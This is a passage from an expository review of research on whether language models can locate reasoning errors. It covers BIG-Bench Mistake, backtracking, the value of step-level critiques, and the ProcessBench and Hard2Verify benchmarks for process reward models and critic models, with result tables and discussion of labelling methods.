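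The same formula gives a rough estimate of GPT-4's error rate per step. Passing 79% of sound traces of average length implies wrongly rejecting about 1% of steps, and passing 14% implies about 8%, so a judge can be right about 92% of sound steps and still reject six out of seven sound traces. In practice the checks aren't independent, since a judge that misreads a notation once will probably misread it again. Clustered errors affect fewer traces for the same error rate per step.

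False alarms also lower localization scores on flawed traces, because a judge that wrongly rejects step 3 gets no credit for the real mistake in step 8. This may partly explain why GPT-4's score on logical deduction fell from 68% to 10% when it wrote out its reasoning. But no prompting method was best for every task. On shuffled objects, where traces average only 5.4 steps, writing out its reasoning raised GPT-4's score from 65% to 91%.

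### Going back to the mistake

The second experiment tested whether a model can repair a trace once someone has found the mistake. PaLM 2 worked on its own traces, and the location came from the labels. Tyen and colleagues call the procedure backtracking:

1. Find the first wrong step in the labels. If there is none, leave the trace alone.
2. Delete that step and everything after it.
3. Have the model write the step again, this time with some randomness, until it produces something different or has made eight attempts.
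4. Let the model finish the trace from there.

In the word-sorting example, PaLM 2 would keep the first three steps and write a new step 4. As a control, the team had it backtrack to a randomly chosen step.

| Task | Wrong answers fixed: true location | Wrong answers fixed: random location | Right answers lost: true location | Right answers lost: random location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 23.5% | 11.8% | 11.1% | 15.6% |
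| Shuffled objects | 43.9% | 20.4% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 21.6% | 11.4% | 13.3% |
| Arithmetic | 18.0% | 10.6% | 0% | 8.9% |
| Brackets | 18.1% | 5.2% | 6.8% | 15.9% |

Using the true location of the mistake fixed 1.7 to 3.5 times as many wrong answers as using a random one. It also turned some right answers into wrong ones, because some traces, like the hypochlorite one, already end correctly and rewriting them can introduce an error. The rates of these losses are imprecise because most tasks had only 45 right answers to lose, and the 6.7% loss on shuffled objects is three traces.

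Backtracking improves accuracy only if the model was wrong often enough to begin with. The team had chosen traces so that about 85% had wrong answers. At the rates in the table, backtracking would raise a model's accuracy on shuffled objects from 50% to 68.6%, but would lower it from 99% to 92.8%. The break-even accuracy is about 87% for shuffled objects and 68% for word sorting.

Tyen and colleagues estimated from simulations that backtracking helps on most tasks if the judge is right about 60 to 70% of the time. None of their judges reached that accuracy overall. They also trained a much smaller model to find mistakes, using four tasks at a time and testing it on the fifth. The smaller model beat PaLM 2 Unicorn on four of the five tasks when Unicorn was asked about whole traces, but the smaller model's best score was only 38%.

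PaLM 2 "corrected" its mistakes only in a weak sense. It continued from a sound beginning, without reading a critique or being told that it had made a mistake. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) calls the result "perhaps unsurprising", because continuing this way takes only the abilities needed to write a solution in the first place. The experiment is good evidence that knowing an error's location is valuable, but it doesn't show that a model can use a criticism.

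### The 2026 retest

The claim in the first half of the paper's title is less true of newer models. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) gave BIG-Bench Mistake to reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Most of them did far better than GPT-4. The table shows two of these models, both from OpenAI, alongside GPT-4's best 2023 score on each task across the different ways of asking.

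| Task | GPT-4 in the retest | GPT-4, best way of asking | gpt-oss-120b | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck languages (brackets) | 17.1% | 44.3% | 73.5% | 88.7% |
| Logical deduction | 40.7% | 67.7% | 78.3% | 82.7% |
| Multistep arithmetic | 44.0% | 44.0% | 90.7% | 91.0% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 62.3% | 90.7% | 92.0% | 92.0% |
| Word sorting | 35.0% | 44.3% | 50.7% | 64.3% |

The retest's GPT-4 figures match the 2023 figures for the whole-trace method, which was usually not GPT-4's best. Compared with GPT-4's best method, the improvement on shuffled objects almost disappears, but the improvements on brackets and arithmetic remain very large. The reasoning models did this without the worked examples that GPT-4 was given. o3 dates from 2025, so newer models probably do better still. o3's average of 84% is well above the level at which backtracking seemed worthwhile in 2023.

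Comparing two versions of the same Qwen3 model suggests how much of this comes from training models to reason. The "thinking" version scored 50.8% on word sorting and the ordinary one 2.8%, but on arithmetic they were nearly equal, at 76.4% and 76.0%. Reasoning models may also avoid some of the accumulated false alarms, because they can flag a step, recheck it and drop the objection before giving a single verdict. The retest can't confirm this because it reports only one accuracy per task, without separating flawed traces from sound ones.

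Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, found a direction in models' internal activity that is associated with recovering from errors. Strengthening this direction in the small model Qwen3-4B raised the share of mistakes the model located in BIG-Bench Mistake from 52% to 56%. In a few settings, it also made the model reject slightly more sound traces.

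Word sorting remains surprisingly hard for o3, even though it only requires knowing the alphabet. One possible reason is the labelling convention. A judge that has seen no examples might reasonably accept a step that leaves out a word, but this would count as a miss under the labels.

"LLMs cannot find reasoning errors" fairly described the models of 2023, but it is now mostly false for reasoning models on these tasks. However, the retest asked models to judge PaLM 2's traces, not their own, and the original paper was also trying to explain why models fail to correct themselves. On self-correction, von Recum and colleagues found that reasoning models usually recover from false steps inserted into their own reasoning.

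Evidence on models checking their own finished work is less encouraging. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) had models and people reconsider their answers to multiple-choice mathematics questions without new information. People's average accuracy rose from 83% to 88%, while none of the five models gained even one percentage point. One of them, DeepSeek-R1, is a reasoning model, but it had little room to improve on its 94.8%.

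Samanta and colleagues found that models locate their own errors better when they write their solutions one distinct step at a time. Depending on the model, 36 to 90% of attempts picked a point at or before the first error, compared with 17 to 67% for the same solutions as continuous text. Three Claude models, not people, supplied the reference error locations. When the models also had to decide whether an answer needed correcting, they fixed 10.8% of wrong answers and broke 3.9% of right ones. Over repeated rounds, they became much worse at recognizing the right answers that were still under review. Some of that decline is probably a selection effect, since the answers a model readily accepts leave the process early.

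### What a critique adds to "that is wrong"

A bare verdict that an answer is wrong gives a model some information, but models don't always benefit from it. Tao and colleagues found that the verdict helped some models more than reshuffling answers at random, but helped others less. *CriticGEC* (2026), a study of Chinese grammar correction, compares verdicts with critiques more directly by giving a model either the message "Incorrect; please try again" or a full critique from a specially trained critic. On one test set, the full critique raised the score from 19.0 to 46.4 on F0.5, a measure that penalizes unnecessary changes more heavily than missed errors. The bare message led the model to find slightly more errors, but a much larger share of its changes were wrong. Critiques from an untrained critic were worse than no feedback.

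Adding the error's location helps, though how much depends on how the model uses it. When Samanta and colleagues had models restart from a point before the first error, the models reached the right answer 2.7 times as often as when they restarted after it. This ratio probably overstates the value of the location, because a model that can find its error may also understand the problem better. *MMErroR* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) found a similar link in questions about images. Gemini 3 Pro answered 85.5% correctly when it had identified the type of error in a flawed explanation, and 74.5% when it had not.

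Shi and colleagues also measured separately how much it helps a model to know where an error is and what kind of error it is. They showed models an image, a question and a flawed explanation, and told them either which step was wrong or what type of error it contained, such as misreading the image or using the wrong outside knowledge.

| Information given | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Llama 4 Maverick |
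|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 81.0% | 80.0% | 73.0% |
| Plus the flawed explanation | 82.5% | 80.5% | 74.0% |
| Plus the number of the wrong step | 84.0% | 82.0% | 75.5% |
| Plus the type of error instead | 90.5% | 89.5% | 76.5% |

For the two stronger models, knowing the type of error helped far more than knowing its location. Each figure comes from 200 questions, so the 1.5-point gain from naming the wrong step amounts to only three questions. The models also answered from scratch with the flawed explanation still in the prompt, whereas backtracking uses the location to determine which text to delete.

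Specific facts also help more than general advice. *Guessing Without Momentum* (2026) examines costly errors that a model made in games when the evidence it needed was already available. On one game level, the model made the right next move in 8 of 16 attempts after a note stated the fact it had missed, but in none of 16 after five sentences of advice to check its work. A broader package of help brought no detectable gain over whole games, so improving the next move didn't necessarily improve the final result.

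*Process Supervision via Verbal Critique Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, 2026) reports the largest direct advantage for step-level critiques. The same critic commented either on each step or only on the final answer, and the model then tried again. The model scored 8.5 points higher with step-level critiques on graduate-level science questions, 10 points higher on competition mathematics and 12.1 points higher on programming.

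These figures come from single runs, and Chen used the number of rounds that gave the best score. The mathematics test has only 30 problems, so a 10-point difference is three problems. On that test, the model scored 26.7% alone and 90.0% with step-level critiques. Taking the most common of five answers, with no critic, gave 88.9%, so most of the improvement evidently didn't require a critique. In another pairing, a model that scored 90.2% alone never got above 80.0% with a critic, even though the critic was slightly better at the problems.

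A model must also be able to use a critique. Samanta and colleagues tried restarting models before the error and also giving them their own written account of it. Adding the account nearly doubled the gain for the gpt-oss models, while smaller models struggled to use it. *Reason, Reward, Refine* (2026), which tests feedback on small models' physics solutions, also reports mixed results. Feedback about misreading the problem reduced such errors in a Llama model with 1 billion parameters but increased them in one with 3 billion.

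A critique may lead a small model to repeat the mistake it is meant to correct. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) studies small models that issue commands to software tools. After seeing a command fail with an error message, the models wrote the same command again in 19% of cases, although it had not been their first choice in any of those cases before. Most of the effect came from having the failed command in the text, whatever the error message said. A critique that quotes a faulty step, as those from Digital Socrates do, could plausibly have the same effect. Backtracking avoids this by deleting the step.

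The quality of the critique matters too, and writing a useful one is harder than spotting an error. In *From Atomic to Agentic* (2026), a test of mathematical problem-solving, models could often point to a wrong step but were much worse at suggesting what to do next. In *Seq@K*, Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared kinds of feedback across several tasks and found that detailed feedback helped only in some combinations of task and model. Models tended to repair far more of their failures when the critic had seen the grading criteria. Such a critic knows what a correct answer must contain, so its success is weak evidence of how useful a critique would be on a problem nobody has solved. Some revisions dealt with every criticism but still failed because they broke something that had been right.

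## ProcessBench: finding the first wrong step in mathematics

Errors in competition mathematics are much harder to label than errors in putting four words in alphabetical order, and a judge that does well on BIG-Bench Mistake may not be able to follow the mathematics at all. ProcessBench, which Alibaba's Qwen team built in 2024, is a widely used test of whether a judge can find such errors. The judge reads a problem and a solution split into steps, then must name the earliest step that contains an error or report that there is none.

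The benchmark has 3,400 solutions to problems from four older collections: 400 to grade-school word problems from GSM8K, and 1,000 each to problems from MATH (high-school competitions), OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH (both mostly olympiad level). Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote the solutions. Some models put a line break after every equation and others wrote long paragraphs, so Zheng and colleagues had another model divide all the solutions into steps of a similar kind.

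The annotators had doctoral-level training in mathematics but still hesitated when they weren't sure how to solve a problem, so the team gave them the reference solutions but still told them to check every step. Three experts labelled each solution. If they disagreed, the team added a fourth and then, if needed, a fifth, until three gave the same label. If no three of the five agreed, the team discarded the solution.

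The team discarded about 30% of all the solutions. This makes the remaining labels more trustworthy but also removes many of the cases that experts found hardest, so the benchmark is probably easier than an unfiltered set would be. Some remaining labels are still debatable. The first three experts agreed on 96% of the sound GSM8K solutions, but on only 48% of the flawed Omni-MATH ones.

### A cosine with the wrong sign

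One problem asks for the integer n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. A small Qwen model reasoned roughly as follows:

1. Cosine repeats every 360°.
2. 568 − 360 = 208, so cos 568° = cos 208°.
3. Cosine is symmetric about 180°, so cos θ = cos(180° − θ), and cos 208° = cos(−28°).
4. Cosine is an even function, so cos(−28°) = cos 28°.

This gives n = 28. The first error is in the third step, which ProcessBench calls step 2 because it counts from 0. Cosine is symmetric about 180°, but the formula for that symmetry is cos θ = cos(360° − θ), which gives the correct answer, 360 − 208 = 152. The model's formula has the wrong sign, since cos(180° − θ) = −cos θ.

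The fourth step correctly applies a true identity to a number that is already wrong, which is why the experts labelled only the first error.

QwQ-32B-Preview, an early open reasoning model, found the error. Its critique tested the formula on 30°, where cos 30° and cos 150° have opposite signs, and then stated the correct identity. Testing a specific value is a good way to refute a general claim, because one counterexample is enough and a reader can check it quickly. However, the critique also set aside the identity cos(180° + θ) = −cos θ as not directly applicable, although substituting θ = 28° gives cos 208° = −cos 28° directly. ProcessBench scores only the model's final answer, the number 2, and gives it full credit.

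### Right answers with a faulty step

Zheng and colleagues selected solutions so that half of each subset has a correct final answer. Among the solutions with correct answers, the share containing a faulty step rises steeply as the problems get harder. The table also shows how well checking the final answer would work on the same solutions, calculated from the team's counts.

| | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
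|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers with a faulty step | 3.5% | 18.8% | 32.2% | 51.8% |
| Flawed solutions an answer check would flag | 97% | 84% | 76% | 66% |
| Balanced accuracy of the answer check | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.83 |

On grade-school problems, checking only the final answer catches almost every flawed solution. On Omni-MATH, it misses a third of them, so if training rewarded a model for every right answer, about half of the rewarded solutions would contain flawed reasoning. The check's balanced accuracy still looks respectable because it passes every sound solution, partly because the team removed the few solutions that had a wrong answer but no error.

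The rate of hidden errors rose with difficulty for all the models, and no model was notably worse than the others. Longer solutions may explain some of the rise, since they offer more chances for error. The rule that a missing justification can count as an error probably matters too, because olympiad problems need more justification than simple arithmetic word problems. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so these rates are not estimates for current models.

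*When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (Advani, 2026) found a much higher figure. In 10,734 traces by three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, 50% to 69% of right answers came with flawed reasoning, depending on the model. These averages include general-knowledge and science questions, but the range for GSM8K alone was 44% to 63%, compared with 3.5% in ProcessBench.

Advani had model judges score each step 1 (correct), 0.5 (partly flawed) or 0 (wrong), and counted a trace as flawed if its average was below 0.8. The same mistake therefore counts for less in a longer trace. A trace of n steps with one wrong step and the rest correct scores 1 − 1/n. The table shows the longest trace that a single wrong step can make "flawed" at each threshold.

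| Threshold | One wrong step | One partly flawed step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3 steps | 1 step |
| 0.8 | 4 steps | 2 steps |
| 0.9 | 9 steps | 4 steps |

At a threshold of 0.8, a four-step solution with one wrong step counts as flawed, but a five-step solution with the same wrong step scores exactly 0.8 and passes. GSM8K solutions in ProcessBench average about five steps, so many with one wrong step would score close to the threshold. Advani tried thresholds from 0.7 to 0.9 but reports the rates only for 0.8, so we can't tell how much the 50% to 69% rates would change at other thresholds.

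However, the threshold can't explain the gap with ProcessBench. A cut-off of 0.8 lets through some solutions that ProcessBench would count as flawed, so the judges must have marked down a great many steps. One possible reason is that a prompt in the paper's appendix asks whether the context fully and correctly supports the step, and a strict judge could reject a correct deduction that the context doesn't spell out. The appendix also describes a yes-or-no scale and different judges from those in the main text, so it isn't clear exactly how the scores arose. The three judges in the main text agreed fairly well (Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.657), but they could share the same mistakes.

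Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, used a much stronger judge, Claude Opus 5.5, on similar models. The judge checked solutions to GSM8K and mid-level MATH problems that each model solved only some of the time. It found an error in the steps leading to 34 of 709 right answers from Qwen2.5-7B (5%) and 120 of 733 from Llama-3.1-8B (16%). Advani's figure for the same Qwen model on GSM8K was 63%. Theron's judge could see the correct answer, which may have made it lenient, but its results are much closer to what human experts found in ProcessBench. For small models on school mathematics, a rate of roughly 5% to 16% is more believable than half or more.

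### Labelling steps by how often the model recovers

A PRM needs far more labelled steps than experts can cheaply provide. Bao, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *SPRM*, describe the usual alternatives and their drawbacks. A model can act as the annotator, but its labels inherit its biases and can change with the wording of the prompt. The other common method, Monte Carlo labelling, needs only the final answer:

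1. Cut a solution off after step i.
2. Have a model finish it N times, with some randomness.
3. Calculate the share of the N continuations that reach the right answer.
4. Label the step good if the share is high enough.

In the train trace, step 2 falsely gives 1.3 hours. Suppose a model finishes the trace eight times from that step, and five of the continuations (0.625) reach 120 km because the model goes back to 1 hour 30 minutes without noting the change. A rule that requires more than half to succeed would label the false step good, and the PRM would learn to score it as correct. The rule can also label a correct step bad, for example when the first step of an olympiad problem leaves so much work that the model fails all eight times.

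Zheng and colleagues make both points more generally. The labels depend on the model that writes the continuations, so they may not suit steps written by other models. Models also often reach right answers through faulty steps, so reaching the right answer is weak evidence that a step is correct, especially on hard problems.

Some models recover from a false step more often than others. Theron cut solutions off just after the first error and let the same model continue. Qwen2.5-7B then reached the right answer 21% of the time, Llama-3.1-8B 13%, Mistral-7B 7% and Phi-4 3%. At those rates, a rule that requires more than half of the continuations to succeed would usually get the label right, but a rule that accepts a single success would not. If each of eight continuations had a 21% chance of success, the probability that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.79⁸, or about 85%. The true figure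 would be lower because some errors are much easier to recover from than others.

*DeepCritic* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter rule. In a solution with a wrong answer, it labelled a step as the first error only if every continuation from that step and from all later steps failed, while more than half succeeded from every earlier step. It discarded wrong solutions that didn't fit this pattern, and kept solutions with right answers only if more than half of the continuations succeeded from every step. This removes many doubtful cases, but a false step that is easy to recover from is still labelled correct. If the next step then contains a mistake that no continuation recovers from, that step is labelled the first error instead.

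The team used these labels to train a critic with 7 billion parameters, and trained another copy on human labels from PRM800K, a large public collection. On ProcessBench, the critic's average F1 was 52.4 before this stage of training, 61.9 after training on 14,200 carefully filtered Monte Carlo examples and 66.3 after training on 40,700 human-labelled ones. The human labels led to a higher score, but there were nearly three times as many of them, so the difference may not be due to their quality. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* reports that a PRM trained on automatically generated "pseudo-labels" did very badly on ProcessBench, and concludes that human step labels still matter for this task.

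Without using step labels or continuations, Bao and colleagues train a small model to predict from a whole solution whether its answer is right, then divide the credit for that prediction among the steps. They also compare each step with similar steps in other solutions. This comparison could catch a false step in a solution that reaches the right answer by luck, because similar steps will often appear in solutions that fail. The resulting PRM averages 60.0 on ProcessBench, which is impressive for a method trained only on whether final answers are right. But it still learns which steps tend to accompany right answers, and a harmless false remark may accompany them as often as a true one.

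### PRMs against critics

Zheng and colleagues compared PRMs with general language models prompted to act as critics. The table gives ProcessBench F1 scores, as percentages, for some of the judges they tested in 2024.

| Judge | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd (PRM, Monte Carlo labels) | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 | 31.5 |
| Skywork 7B (PRM) | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 | 42.1 |
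| The Qwen team's own 7B model (PRM, human labels) | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| GPT-4o (critic) | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview (critic) | 88.0 | 78.7 | 57.8 | 61.3 | 71.5 |
| o1-mini (critic) | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |

The best PRM was one that the team trained on PRM800K, a dataset of human step labels. PRMs trained without those labels did tolerably on easy problems but much worse on hard ones. On OlympiadBench, the Skywork PRM accepted only 32% of correct solutions and found the first wrong step in only 18% of flawed ones. The team had chosen Skywork's score cut-off on GSM8K, but using the best cut-off for OlympiadBench raised its F1 there only from 22.9 to 27.1, so the scores themselves were poor.

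An F1 in the twenties is worse than it looks, because most errors occur in the first few steps and a judge can locate some of them by guessing. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) estimates that a method given a solution known to be flawed, and using only the position of the steps, could locate about 19% of errors in GSM8K and MATH and 22.5% in Omni-MATH. Math-Shepherd located 14% on Omni-MATH. It had the harder task of first deciding whether there was an error, but a judge that uses the mathematical content should still do better than a method that uses only position.

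Zheng and colleagues concluded that existing PRMs usually do worse than the top critics, and suggested that critics benefit from "thinking" before they judge. Much of the gap could come from size, however. The PRMs in the table have 7 billion parameters, and the critics are bigger or far more heavily trained. The team's own PRM, trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, averaged 56.5, while the original model averaged only 19.9 when prompted to act as a critic. For a small model, training on human labels evidently mattered more than being able to write a critique.

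DeepCritic is a fairer test of whether writing a critique helps, because Yang and colleagues trained a model of the same size as the PRM on the same collection of human labels and had it write a critique before each verdict. In their tests, it scored 66.3, compared with 57.0 for the PRM. But the starting models were different, and DeepCritic also learned from long critiques by a model ten times its size, so writing critiques may not explain the whole difference.

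The open critics in the table also had an advantage. QwQ-32B-Preview's score comes from a majority vote over eight critiques, while GPT-4o and o1-mini wrote only one each. With a single critique and no random sampling, QwQ averaged 49.1, well below GPT-4o.

### What the written reasons add

Zheng, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Critic-CoT*, tested the value of written reasons by removing them. They trained Llama-3-70B to critique its own solutions in three formats. In the first, the critic analyses each step in writing and then labels it correct or incorrect. In the second, it gives only the labels. In the third, it states only whether the solution contains an error. The verdicts concern whole solutions, so the test measures error detection but not localization.

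| | GSM8K: verdicts correct | GSM8K: wrong solutions flagged | MATH500: verdicts correct | MATH500: wrong solutions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written analysis and step labels | 92.3% | 58.2% | 72.2% | 73.7% |
| Step labels only | 89.5% | 22.8% | 63.8% | 35.9% |
| One verdict for the whole solution | 88.0% | 28.9% | 63.0% | 39.0% |

The first and third columns are misleading as evidence that writing helps, though they are the evidence usually cited. The reported figures imply that each critic judged solutions written by its own version of the model, and those versions were not equally good at mathematics. The version trained with written analysis solved 91.7% of GSM8K problems, and the version trained with only step labels solved 88.0%. A critic that accepted every solution would have scored those same percentages. The critic trained with written analysis beat that baseline by 0.6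 points, and the critic trained with only step labels beat it by 1.5.

The share of wrong solutions flagged is much better evidence. The critic that wrote an analysis caught about twice as many wrong solutions on both tests as the critic that gave only labels, but it also raised more false alarms. On GSM8K, 53% of its objections were correct, against 68% for the labels-only critic. Whether catching more errors justifies the extra false alarms depends on how much harm a missed error does.

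Critic-CoT also trains its critic to approve of flawed reasoning when the answer is right, which is a serious weakness for judging explanations. To build training data without human labels, Zheng, Lou and colleagues kept a critique of a wrong solution only if the critique led to a corrected solution with the right answer. If the solution already had the right answer, they kept only critiques that found no error, assuming that any objection was probably mistaken. People checked 100 of these approving critiques for MATH solutions and found that 8 had missed an error.

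The same check also measures whether critiques are correct, which is rarely measured. For solutions with a wrong answer, people accepted a critique only if it identified both the first wrong step and why it was wrong. They accepted 86% of these critiques on GSM8K and 85% on MATH. The critiques had already passed the filter, so unfiltered ones would presumably be accepted less often.

### Scores in 2026

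The distinction between PRMs and critics has become less clear. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *GPRM*, call their model a PRM, but it writes an analysis of each step before giving its verdict, which makes it a critic in the sense used here. The 14-billion-parameter version averages 75.8 on ProcessBench, and the 4-billion-parameter version averages 74.3. The larger version scores about the same on Omni-MATH (75.3) as on GSM8K (74.7), whereas every judge in the 2024 table did considerably worse on Omni-MATH, the harder set. These averages are a big advance for small judges but are still far below the 87.9 that o1-mini scored in 2024.

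It is harder to say how well the best current models do. Papers from November 2026, including those by Zhang and colleagues and Bao and colleagues, still use the 2024 scores for GPT-4o and o1-mini to compare with commercial models, so their comparisons don't show the state of the art.

In a partial update, Theron tested whether Claude Opus 5.5 was a suitable judge by running it on 200 solutions from the GSM8K and MATH subsets, half of them flawed. It located 85 of the 100 errors exactly and passed 97 of the 100 sound solutions, which gives an F1 of about 91. This score isn't comparable with those in the table, because the prompt included the reference solution and the final answer, which a judge in the standard test doesn't see. The setting is still reasonable for labelling traces, since the human experts had reference solutions too.

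Even with that help, the result is almost the same as o1-mini's in 2024. Without reference solutions, o1-mini located 88.9% of errors on GSM8K and 83.5% on MATH, and passed 97.9% and 95.1% of sound solutions. Scores on these two easier subsets are probably close to their ceiling, since a leading model of 2026 is probably better than o1-mini at finding mistakes in school mathematics. In 9 of the 15 misses, Claude chose a step next to the labelled one, and some of these may be disagreements about where an error starts. With only 100 flawed solutions, the margin of error is also about 7 points either way.

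Judges score lower on harder material such as the competition proofs in Hard2Verify, which leaves more room for improvement. ProcessBench's easier subsets are now more useful for checking that a judge is competent than for ranking the best judges.

A separate judge is still worthwhile, at least for small models. Theron asked four of them to state their confidence after each step as they solved problems. At the step where they made their first error, their average confidence that the step was correct ranged from 95.3% to 99.9%. Confidence that the solution was still on track fell by 10 points or more at fewer than 9% of first errors in Llama, and at fewer than 2% in the other three.

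### Where an error begins and where it shows

A judge that reads a solution from start to finish will often flag the first step that looks wrong. That step may come after the first error, because an early wrong step can look reasonable and cause trouble only when a later step relies on it.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, deal with this by checking each step in two directions. The incoming check tests whether the step follows from the problem and the earlier steps, and the outgoing check tests whether it supports the next step. If a step passes the first check but fails the second, the method splits it and its successor into smaller pieces and rechecks them. It then lists up to five suspect steps, rewrites each one, and tests whether the rewrite removes the inconsistency. Finally, it compares the suspects and picks the most likely origin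 of the error.

The main example is medical. A ten-year-old boy with newly developed diabetes needs daily insulin, and the question is what is damaging his islet cells. In a deliberately corrupted trace, step 2 asserts a cause without adequate support. Steps 3 and 4 discuss genes and immune cells and look fine. Step 5 mentions "furosemide-producing beta cells", which is absurd because furosemide is a drug and beta cells produce insulin. A method that checks only forwards picked step 5 as the error, while the two-way method correctly picked step 2.

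The example is weaker support for the method than it could be. An unsupported claim about causes seems unlikely to lead anyone to write "furosemide", so the trace may contain two separate errors. If so, the forward method missed the subtle error and caught the obvious one, which is an ordinary failure of detection.

The two-way method's gains on ProcessBench are small. Wang and colleagues report that on the GSM8K subset, it located 0 to 6 percentage points more errors than the forward method across four underlying models. With Qwen2.5-72B, which had the largest gain, the share of sound solutions passed fell from 97% to 91%. GSM8K solutions are short, so an error can affect few later steps. On an artificial task of repeatedly adding numbers in a triangle, the forward method was slightly ahead with two rows (99.4% against 98.4%), but the two-way method was well ahead with eight rows (56.5%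 against 46.6%). On medical traces, the two-way method located 8 to 15 points more errors, but it also rejected more sound traces with every model.

Zhang and colleagues also let their judge read ahead, but for almost the opposite purpose. Reasoning models often try an idea, find that it doesn't work and change course. A judge that sees only the earlier steps may call such a detour the first error. When the judge could read the later steps, it put the first error in the wrong place in 15.7% of cases, down from 37.6%. The team attributes this drop largely to these detours.

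Later steps can therefore show that a seemingly sound early step is wrong, or that a seemingly wrong one is acceptable. But a judge that accepts a false step because the solution later reaches the right answer repeats the mistake of Monte Carlo labelling. It should accept the step only if the solution later withdraws the false claim, and the train trace never withdraws the 1.3-hour figure.

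## Hard2Verify: judging every step of competition proofs

Every attempt to prove that √2 is irrational ends with the statement that √2 is irrational, so an answer check would pass even the worthless attempts. Most ProcessBench problems have a short answer, and a judge that can work out the right one knows that a solution with a different answer contains an error. The judge has no such clue when it grades a proof, so it has to assess the reasoning itself.

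In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested judges mostly on open-ended problems. They took 80 problems from olympiads and similar competitions, none of them public before July 2024. Three leading models of the time (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4) wrote solutions in separate steps, and the team kept 200 solutions, with 1,860 steps in total. By the team's count, 78.5% of the benchmark is open-ended, compared with 10.3% of ProcessBench.

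The labelling took 52 annotators more than 500 hours. Grading a solution took 90 minutes on average, and reviewing it took another 63. Annotators had the official solutions and could also consult language models, so the labels aren't entirely independent of the kind of model that the benchmark evaluates.

The annotators marked 1,080 steps correct and 780 wrong. The reported rates imply that only 42 of the 200 solutions were entirely correct. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were entirely correct.

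### What counts as a wrong step

A true step still counts as wrong if the proof hasn't justified it. When a solution uses a theorem, the annotator checks that the theorem's conditions hold and that the solution applies it correctly. A step like "Case 2 is similar" passes only if the argument for case 1 also works for case 2.

Pandit and colleagues describe two steps that experts rejected but Seed-OSS-36B, a fairly strong open model, accepted. In one, Gemini showed that an equation held for a single input and then treated it as an identity between polynomials. This is a serious gap, because x² and x are equal at x = 1 but different polynomials. In the other, Claude had to cover every number α that is not an even integer. It wrote α as a whole number m plus a fraction β, but considered only odd m with β at least 2/3, which leaves out numbers such as 2.1.

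When a proof omits a case, there is no step for the missing case that annotators can mark. They mark the last step if the whole proof omits the case, and if the argument for an intermediate result omits it, they mark the step that states that result. A judge that marks the step where the proof first divides into cases could make the same criticism and get no credit for the location.

ProcessBench labels only the first error, but Pandit and colleagues label every step in Hard2Verify. They count a step as wrong if it relies in any way on an earlier wrong step, even if its own logic is fine. Suppose step 3 of the train trace had correctly worked out that 80 × 1.3 is 104. It would still be wrong under this rule, because the 1.3 is wrong. A later step that doesn't use the mistake can still be right, so a judge has to track which steps depend on which.

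This rule strongly affects scores on individual steps. If a ten-step proof goes wrong in step 4 and every later step relies on that mistake, seven steps are wrong.

| Steps the judge flags | Wrong steps caught | First error located |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 10 | 7 of 7 | Yes |
| 4 only | 1 of 7 | Yes |
| 6 to 10 | 5 of 7 | No |

A judge that finds the original mistake and stops there gets a much lower step score than one that misses it but notices an error two steps later. Scoring only the first error avoids this but ignores any second, unrelated mistake.

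### Three tasks and what they expose

Pandit and colleagues set three tasks. In the first, the judge gives a verdict on every step. In the second, a solution passes only if the judge passed every step. The third is the ProcessBench task of finding the first wrong step. All three use the same kind of F1 as ProcessBench, calculated over steps in the first task and over solutions in the other two. The table shows some of the 2025 scores.

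| Judge | Every step | Whole solution | First error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.8 | 89.5 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.1 | 85.5 | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 74.6 | 83.7 | 60.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.4 | 73.4 | 39.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 35.5 | 64.9 | 37.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.4 | 28.2 | 2.5 |

Scores on whole solutions are the highest because a judge gets credit for rejecting a flawed solution even if it blames the wrong step. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) distinguishes three ways to fail at finding the first error: accepting a flawed solution, naming the wrong step, and rejecting a sound solution. The reported rates imply that GPT-5, judging step by step, accepted 10 of the 158 flawed solutions, named the wrong step in another 41, and rejected 6 of the 42 sound ones. It had more trouble locating the first error than noticing that a solution was flawed.

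Those counts give an F1 of 75.7, higher than the 69.7 in the table, which comes from asking GPT-5 directly for the first wrong step. Asking for a verdict on every step and taking the first "no" worked better for GPT-5 and raised Gemini's score from 52.5 to 62.8, but it lowered Seed-OSS-36B's from 45.2 to 33.6. Pandit and colleagues suggest that the longer task makes a judge inspect each step more closely, which helps only if the judge is good at assessing steps.

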